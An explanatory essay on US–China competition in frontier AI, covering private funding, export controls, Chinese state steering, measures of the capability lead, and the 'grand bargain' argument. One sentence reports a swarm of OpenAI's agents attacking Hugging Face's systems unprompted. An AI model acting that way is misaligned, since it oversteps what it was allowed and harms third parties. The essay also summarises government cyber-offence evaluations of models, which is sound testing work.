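# Can private companies keep the United States ahead in frontier AI?

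## How frontier AI came to be built by private firms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write, reason, produce software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. In the United States, private companies build them with private money and largely to their own plans, which is unusual for a technology that the US and Chinese governments both treat as strategic. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Collins (2025) gave this arrangement much of the credit for the American lead over China but warned that it was reaching its limits. Both men had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

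### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights produce nonsense. The developer's computers feed the model text, code and images, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Anyone with the finished weights can run the model without having paid for the training, so the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) explains that anyone may download, modify and deploy such a model, even if the training data stay private.

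Training takes data, researchers, electricity and compute, which is the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost from hardware prices, energy use, cloud rental rates and staff pay. It found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, which compounds to roughly a thousandfold over eight years. For a handful of models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put chips and other server hardware at 47–67% of development cost, research staff at 29–49% and energy at only 2–6%. Those models are now several generations old, so the shares have probably changed. Although energy accounts for little of the cost, a project will still stop if the company cannot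 get enough of it.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models. A competitor who learns which experiments worked can avoid much of that cost. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more compute than building the model did.

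Few American companies can assemble all this. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three that began as model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four technology giants with their own models (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul sees OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies competing at the very front. This leading group is not fixed, though. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported in September that new models from Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) ranked alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, above Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model.

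### Why the state did not build it

Earlier technologies of similar importance developed differently from frontier AI. According to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), academics usually do the early research, a government then funds work towards a national purpose, and private industry gets involved once the technology has matured and officials partly understand its dangers. Nuclear energy is the textbook case. European academics supplied the early ideas, the US government launched the Manhattan Project to turn them into a bomb, and companies could not run civilian power plants until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed it. Space flight also began as a government programme, and the internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded.

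Companies took part in all of this. Buchanan and Collins point out that DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler worked on the Manhattan Project and profited from it. Those projects differed from AI in who chose the goal and who paid. Frontier AI has largely skipped the government stage of the sequence. Companies are scaling up and selling the technology while everyone is still finding out what it can do.

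Buchanan and Collins attribute the difference to demand, capital and infrastructure. A nuclear weapon or a moon rocket had no immediate commercial use, so only the state would pay for one. AI companies found paying users early, for coding among other things. That revenue, and the promise of far more, drew investment on a scale that once only governments could have matched; J.P. Morgan's analysts estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Part of the infrastructure also existed already. The hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centres, had spent years learning to build and operate them for other customers. Training a model is a demanding use of much the same skill, which private industry had mastered and the government had not.

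This explanation seems right, but it only shows why companies were able to build frontier AI without the state. It doesn't show that they would do it better, because Washington never ran a rival programme for comparison. Capital also arrived because investors expected a return, and CNAS treats the profitability of model developers as an open question. Shareholders will not keep funding models that will never make money, whereas a government can keep paying for an unprofitable project such as a moon landing.

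### What the government contributed

Private AI firms built on government-funded science, including the research behind personal computing and the internet, and they still draw on publicly funded work. Public funding is small compared with private investment. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the private share, because it leaves out military research and the private figure also covers buildings and chips. It also doesn't account for timing, since basic research costs far less than a data centre and comes decades earlier, when no investor would fund it.

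The government also contributes through export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad or require a licence for it. The first Trump administration began to restrict China's access to advanced chips, Biden expanded the controls greatly, and the second Trump administration has loosened some. The controls have the most effect on extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which prints the extremely fine circuits that the best chips require. They keep China from buying it. According to JPMorganChase, Chinese manufacturers can partly compensate with older tools and extra steps, but at higher cost and in much smaller volumes. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have imposed controls alongside the American ones, which no company could have arranged. The controls protect the lead of American model developers by denying American chip designers a large market,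 and the chip designers have lobbied hard against them.

The government also tests frontier models, by agreement with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary process for developers to give federal agencies access to a model for 30 days before release. The order did not create a licensing system, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes.

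The order that set up the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which is meant to join the seventeen national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data into a single AI platform for research. As the Hamiltonian Journal observes, it is a tool for scientists in government laboratories and has no mechanism for using private companies' capacity to scale. The federal government has not set up its own programme to build frontier models.

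### The private-sector model defined

In the private-sector model, firms fund, build, own and release frontier models, while the state acts mainly as customer, rule-maker and funder of basic research. Buchanan and Collins describe it as development with "remarkably little direct government meddling or resourcing", which leaves room for indirect government involvement.

Government still shapes the market for frontier AI. Officials decide which foreign customers may buy American chips and which foreign researchers may work in American laboratories, and federal, state and local authorities all influence whether a data centre gets permits and power. Even a company that funds and designs a model entirely on its own depends on many public decisions before it can train the model.

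Frontier AI development also differs from defence contracting. When an air force orders a fighter jet, the government writes the specification, pays for most of the development, and decides who else may buy the aircraft. A frontier developer chooses what to train, pays for it with investors' money and sales revenue, offers it to the public, and sells the government a version of the same model. It may also try to set terms for the government's use. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work on condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's objection led to a public dispute in early 2026.

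The definition includes the word "mainly" because the boundary is a matter of degree. Of the four activities the definition assigns to firms, release is the least secure. In mid-2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. The Cairo Review describes this and similar episodes as soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over companies that remain privately owned. So far, firms still mainly fund, build and own frontier AI.

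### China's private labs and the state that steers them

China's frontier AI also comes from competing companies rather than a single state project. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, is a start-up. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large internet companies, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026. Gul counts dozens of such developers, which compete with one another as fiercely as with the Americans.

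In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) find that Beijing intends to keep capital-intensive and security-sensitive sectors for state-owned enterprises and leave fast-moving fields, including AI, to private firms. It steers those firms through tools that include regulation, Communist Party organisations inside companies, small state shareholdings known as golden shares, and official designations that bring cheaper credit and research subsidies. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering", a better term than nationalisation.

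Money is one of the Chinese state's stronger means of influence. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. That figure covers the whole market rather than AI alone, but state-backed institutions also joined China's technology giants in DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported. Even so, the state has not outspent American investors. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, gives an economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private funding for AI in the United States reached $285 billion in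 2025 alone, though Beijing and the state banks also pledged hundreds of billions of dollars that year.

The Chinese state also supplies compute. Local governments issue vouchers that companies redeem for time in data centres, which lowers the cost of starting up, although FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) notes that the scheme's scale is limited. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 adds a national network to send work to underused data centres, government purchases of computing services, and cheaper compute for small firms. Procurement and technical standards also let the state influence what companies build, since a company that wants public customers must meet their specifications. According to American Affairs, China regulates algorithms closely but subsidises physical infrastructure, whereas the United States has hesitated to regulate algorithms but has put many regulatory barriers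 in the way of construction.

Sources disagree about how far Chinese AI labs serve the military. Buchanan and Collins cite the Defense Department's view that large companies such as Tencent are pillars of "military-civil fusion", the policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, and says that Anthropic, by contrast, has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. These statements can both be true. The Party can demand a company's help whenever it likes, which is a serious difference from the American position, but that power doesn't make a commercial laboratory a weapons programme. The lack of evidence is also less informative because China's system is so closed.

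Officials can over-steer, directing companies so heavily that they damage the talent, initiative and freedom to experiment that made the companies useful. DiPippo and colleagues warn that when capital and compute depend on official favour, firms can be rewarded for political positioning over commercial performance. DeepSeek is the clearest case. After R1's success, officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to a Financial Times report relayed in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Training of the next model ran into persistent technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the model, and had to delay its release.

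Data centres are a less clear-cut example. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build them to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand or grid capacity. Estimates from early 2025 suggested that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be idle. This is partly because of too much state direction and partly because the export controls leave some data centres without the advanced chips they need.

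Beijing seems aware of the problem. The new plan promises leading companies more say over their technical approach and spending on state-funded projects, though Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, another contributor to the forum, thinks it has many aspirations but few specifics. Pressure that looks foolish one year may also work later. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei's chips less than a year after the failed attempt came to light.

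## What it means to lead, and how large the American lead is

Whether private companies can keep the United States ahead in AI depends on what "ahead" means. A country can lead by having the most capable models, the most compute, the most people and businesses using its AI at home and abroad, or the armed forces that use AI best. Many arguments about "the AI race" conflate these kinds of leadership. The United States clearly leads in models and compute, but its position on adoption and military use is harder to judge.

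### Four kinds of leadership

More compute helps a developer build better models, but a large advantage in compute may produce only a small lead. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, yet its best models are only months ahead. A developer with fewer chips can use them sparingly and learn from the leaders.

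American companies lead on adoption, measured by users and revenue. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But revenue understates Chinese influence, because most Chinese developers make their best models open-weight, which brings in little money. For example, Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported, so its customers were using Chinese AI.

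Muhaj and Kennedy argue in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (2026) that the United States could build the best AI and still lose the global market. They say most customers need a model that is cheap, works in their language and runs on modest infrastructure, rather than the most capable one, and that switching is expensive once customers have built their systems around a model. The essay warns that this could happen but gives no market shares to show that it is happening.

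A model can also lead in capability but trail in use. When Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had seen. It beat OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on seven of the eight benchmarks for which the agency published scores. A month after release, however, it had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as gpt-oss had at the same age. By contrast, an earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

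The evidence on armed forces is the thinnest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, says that the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. Armed forces also keep such systems secret, so outsiders may learn what a military has bought but not how well it uses it.

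A weaker model in wide use could matter more than a stronger one that few soldiers or factories use. The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan as accepting models a year or two behind and putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the Americans do. Anthropic considers model capability the most important area of competition because it drives the others, but accepts that faster adoption could make up for weaker models.

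Relying on private companies affects the four kinds of lead differently. Companies earn money from having the best model and the most paying customers, so they have strong reasons to pursue both. They have less reason to give away cheap models for poor countries, and they can't decide how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI. If America fell behind in cheap models abroad, that might well reflect a limit of private firms, whereas slow military adoption would be mostly the government's failure.

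### Turning a lead into months

Analysts usually express the capability lead in months. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines it in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because measuring the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

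Measuring even the backward-looking gap takes some judgement. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. An analyst can report the ages of those two models as a range, or fit a trend line to each country's scores and measure the time between the lines at the same score. Trend lines smooth out the effect of lucky release timing, but they also hide a sudden change of pace, which may be what people want to know about.

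Both methods need a single scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds one with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model gets one number for its capability. A program estimates all these numbers together by looking for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and nobody has to set each benchmark's weight by hand. The index still inherits the faults of its benchmarks, and many of them are public, so developers can train for them.

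Leads on some popular scales can't be converted to months without also looking up dates. On the website Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464. Some accounts reported this as a gap of 2.7%, which is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce it to 1.6% without changing anything about the models.

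The difference in points does have a meaning. Under the standard Elo formula, which comes from chess, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or 91%. For d = 39 the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0975)), which is about 0.556. Voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time and the Chinese one 44%. Someone who tried each model a few times might not notice. Votes also measure what people like, and they may like a clear layout or a friendly tone as much as a correct answer.

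### The estimates before July 2026

Epoch AI has the longest record. Every model that has topped its ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This average indicates the usual gap but does not show whether it is shrinking.

Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, for selected partners only, and released a comparable one, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after finishing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead, by the writer's personal estimate.

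The US government's testers at CAISI reached a similar figure using a different method. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). The tests, some of them private, covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly equal to the leading American models of the time, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, from August 2025. Mathematics was the only field in which it nearly matched the best models.

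Private tests have an advantage because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen, but outsiders can't check the tests. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer. According to The Decoder, CAISI's data showed the American lead widening, while the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, showed it holding steady.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the gap narrowing, though only in cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. The leading open-weight models, China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, slightly above CAISI's estimate. The closeness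 of the two estimates gives some reason to trust the level CAISI found. The direction of the trend was still in dispute when Moonshot released its next model.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* summarises a report published that weekend by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who claimed that China had caught up at the frontier and that the gap was now a matter of weeks.

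Judging by release dates, K3 was about five to seven weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's index. It came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and Opus 4.8 only 49 days before.

The lag was much longer on the ECI. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which were K3's strengths, make up more than half of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. On Arena, K3 ranked first in front-end coding but only ninth for general text, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

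The ECI estimate is rough too, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models had been gaining about 14.3 points a year, and at that pace the interval covers more than three and a half months of progress. The difference between a four-month gap and a six-month gap was therefore within the margin of error. The difference between estimates of five weeks and five months was probably real, and it came mainly from the choice of tests.

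The projected lag was even longer. scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This forecast assumes that both countries continue at their past pace, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

A week after K3's launch, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, reaching a series of milestones on the way. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. K3 never reached the last and most serious milestone, which is running any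 code the attacker likes on the target machine. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

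This is strong evidence that K3 had not caught up in hacking, where the US government has a particular interest in staying ahead, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. They also measured the American models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The simulated network had no defenders, so even the successful attempt shows only that K3 could break into a small, poorly protected company once someone had given it a way in.

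Fedasiuk's claim was about right for web coding and everyday office tasks and wrong for advanced mathematics and hacking. Companies choosing a supplier may care more about the first group, so a five-month lead in capability may not protect American prices. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, thinks investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses came to prefer free, customisable Chinese models to expensive closed ones.

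### The estimates of autumn 2026

In the two months after K3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with a Gemini 4 model. Chinese developers released cheaper, faster "Flash" models but no new flagship. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes a wave of doubt at home about whether Chinese models were finished and whether they had ever done more than copy.

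Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, eased some of that doubt in late October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and that the gap between the best open-weight and best closed models was set to fall from 12 points to three. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The October and December reports may rest on different versions of the index, but new releases alone could produce a swing like this, so the gap will look small if it is measured just after a Chinese launch.

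The December estimates that draw on many tests are close to Epoch's long-run average. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind before allowing for unreleased models. Six to seven months seems the best single estimate of the lead in general capability. The lead is shorter in coding, and EconoTimes reports that K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match a closed American model on another Artificial Analysis index.

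But the gap in ability can grow even when the gap in months stays the same. Fable 5 scored about 160 on the ECI in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's November newsletter. Anthropic gained about 14 points in five months, which would have taken about a year on OpenAI's earlier trend. If progress has sped up that much, being six months behind now means a larger gap in ability than it did in 2025.

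This is a fairly good record for the private-sector model. American companies have led at the frontier continuously since 2023, and their lead at the end of 2026 was close to its average. Export controls helped, so the government deserves part of the credit. The record also doesn't show whether a lead of half a year is enough.

### How large a lead is enough

American officials say they want to keep the lead but don't say how large it should be. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays a clip in which Treasury Secretary Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep it that way. In May 2026, Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, roughly two to four times the current one.

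The company wants such a lead partly for security. Mythos Preview could find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own, and if a Chinese developer had built it first, Beijing would have been first to use it. The company also wants a lead for safety, because when two countries are close, developers feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to make rules that might slow their own side.

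Anthropic's chief executive took the second reason much further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

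On this view, a lead is time that the leader can give up by slowing down. If American developers worked at half their normal pace for a year while Chinese developers carried on as before, the Americans would lose six months of progress, and a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. Amodei accepts this limit and therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI.

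President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, every month counts. If he is right, the lead is too small to allow a slowdown. But his argument assumes that Chinese progress would continue unchanged during an American slowdown. ChinaTalk disputes this because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. It estimates that without those models they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

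That reasoning applies better to delayed releases than to slower development. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to absorb, so an American slowdown would take a while to affect it. ChinaTalk accepts that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

Other critics worry about who would control the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. An agreed limit could keep Anthropic in first place. Embedded evaluators and government involvement would address some of this concern, but only if the companies didn't write the rules themselves. This objection doesn't dispute the claim that a lead provides time.

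Pursuing the lead may also use up the time it is supposed to provide. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates the whole field. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence to set them a good example, and that it could set that example from second place. The same problem arises between countries. If Washington tries to build a larger lead before it slows down, American companies have to go faster first, and the risks that worry Amodei arrive sooner.

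Export controls and action against copying could widen the gap without that acceleration, by slowing China. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing can respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough to satisfy those who want a bigger one. People in Washington who favoured a bigger lead had no clear answer when asked how far ahead the United States needed to be, and their policies implied that more was always better. Qian argues that when someone points out that Chinese models are consistently months behind, the conversation moves to some other Chinese advantage, such as data, electricity or the popularity of open-weight models. Many of these advantages are weaker than they sound.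 For example, developers in both countries train largely on the same Western internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, despite the claim that China's surveillance state gives its developers more training data. Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, and that as long as the fear remains, people can always cite the need to "get ahead first" as a reason not to regulate.

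The argument against changing the subject is persuasive, but it would go too far to call every such worry a mistake. Adoption and military use are separate kinds of leadership, and a government can reasonably care about them even when its companies have the best models. Uncertainty is another good reason to want a margin. Estimates of K3's lag ranged from five weeks to five months, and nobody outside a laboratory knows what it has not yet released. But people who want a larger lead can at least say how large it should be, as Anthropic does with its range of 12 to 24 months.

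The argument that restricting technology would help China is much older than these measurements of the American lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In July 2026, around the release of K3, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would push innovation abroad and leave the field to China, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

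## The argument that the private model is reaching its limits

Buchanan and Collins wrote their November/December 2025 essay after leaving the Biden White House, where Buchanan was a special adviser for AI and Collins was director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. They disclose Buchanan's advisory work for Anthropic just after citing that company's estimate of how much electricity the industry will need. AI companies would benefit from much of what the essay recommends. Buchanan and Collins also have a record to defend. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan names himself and Collins among the officials who saw early on how much compute mattered, the idea behind Biden's export controls. These ties don't make their argument wrong, but they are a good reason to look for independent evidence.

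### The argument step by step

The essay doesn't number its premises, but the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The American lead depends on inputs that have to keep growing, especially compute and the electricity to run it.
2. Energy, foreign talent and protection from espionage now limit that growth.
3. Only the state can provide or facilitate these things.
4. China's system supplies some of them better.
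5. So without closer ties between the state and the companies, the American lead will shrink and may disappear.

The authors take closer ties to mean a "grand bargain" in which the state helps AI companies with energy, talent and security, and the companies help the state use and oversee AI.

Buchanan believes frontier AI needs growing inputs because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. The essay expects a great deal of growth, citing Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. If the premise is right, the companies that add compute fastest should keep producing the best models, and a company whose compute stops growing should fall behind. The evidence so far is mixed. The United States leads in both compute and models, but its huge advantage in compute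 has given it a lead of only months in models. Slower growth might therefore hurt the United States less than the essay implies.

The second premise is about the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits growth, so that more of anything else would help little. If a company has unused chips because it lacks the power to run them, electricity is the binding constraint, and buying more chips won't help. Idle chips would therefore be good evidence that power is the binding constraint, while finding powered data centres waiting for chips would be evidence against it. The essay quotes Amazon's chief executive calling power the "single biggest constraint", but this is weak evidence because it comes from an executive who wants more electricity.

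A shortage of talent could hold companies back at the same time as a shortage of electricity, because power limits how much compute a company can run and researchers determine how well it uses that compute. Projects that stall because a laboratory can't hire the people it wants would be evidence that talent is holding companies back. This part of the premise would fail if laboratories kept hiring the people they needed despite stricter visa rules, or if AI took over enough of the research.

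Espionage doesn't really belong in this premise, because theft reduces the American lead without limiting American growth. When a spy copies a model's weights, the American company can go on working as before while its Chinese competitor speeds up. Proof that a leading Chinese model relied on stolen weights or methods would support the authors' concern. A lack of known cases is weaker evidence against it, because successful theft can go undetected.

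The words "provide or facilitate" make the third premise easier to defend but less informative. They cover visas, which only a government can issue, but also power plants, which the essay says companies should pay for, with the government mainly letting them build on a reasonable schedule. The best test is whether companies can work around the state at a tolerable cost, for example by generating their own power or hiring their own security experts. The essay describes one such workaround, building data centres in the Gulf, but objects that a foreign government could then switch off facilities that the American economy and military depend on. So a company might solve its own power problem in a way that leaves the country worse off.

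The comparison with China is strongest on electricity. The authors say that China generates more than twice as much as the United States and that its lead is growing, but they also call its chip shortage a "devastating" disadvantage. If chips are the main limit on China's AI companies, extra electricity does little for them today. The authors answer that Beijing is preparing for when it gets the chips. Rapid growth in Chinese AI after an increase in chip supply would support that answer, while powered but idle Chinese data centres would suggest that the electricity advantage hasn't mattered yet.

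The essay is less convincing on how closely the Chinese state and its AI companies work together, which it presents as an advantage Beijing already has. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan said that cooperation is easier for China but that he would love to know how true this is in practice. He wondered whether companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were working with the military or keeping some distance from the state. Detailed evidence of what these companies do for the armed forces, and what they get in return, would help settle the question.

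The conclusion is hard to test because the authors don't say how much the lead will shrink or by when. They expected the limits to become more evident in the "coming months and years". A year later the lead was close to its long-run average, so the predicted erosion hadn't shown up. That counts only slightly against them, because power plants take years to build and a student who stayed away in 2025 might not have joined a laboratory until 2030. The conclusion would be confirmed if the lead fell below its past range of four to 14 months and stayed there while American companies ran short of power or people. If the lead shrank because Washington sold China more chips, that would be little evidence about the limits of private companies. If the lead held for several more years without closer ties, the conclusion would be wrong.

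### Three kinds of constraint

The essay treats energy, talent and security as parts of one problem, but they differ in who is causing the trouble and what would fix it.

| Kind of constraint | Examples | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state withholds something | Building permits, visas | Grant it, or grant it faster |
| Only the state can supply something | Counter-intelligence | Supply it, perhaps on conditions |
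| Companies' incentives diverge from the national interest | Chip sales abroad, security spending | Change the incentives through rules, payments or conditions |

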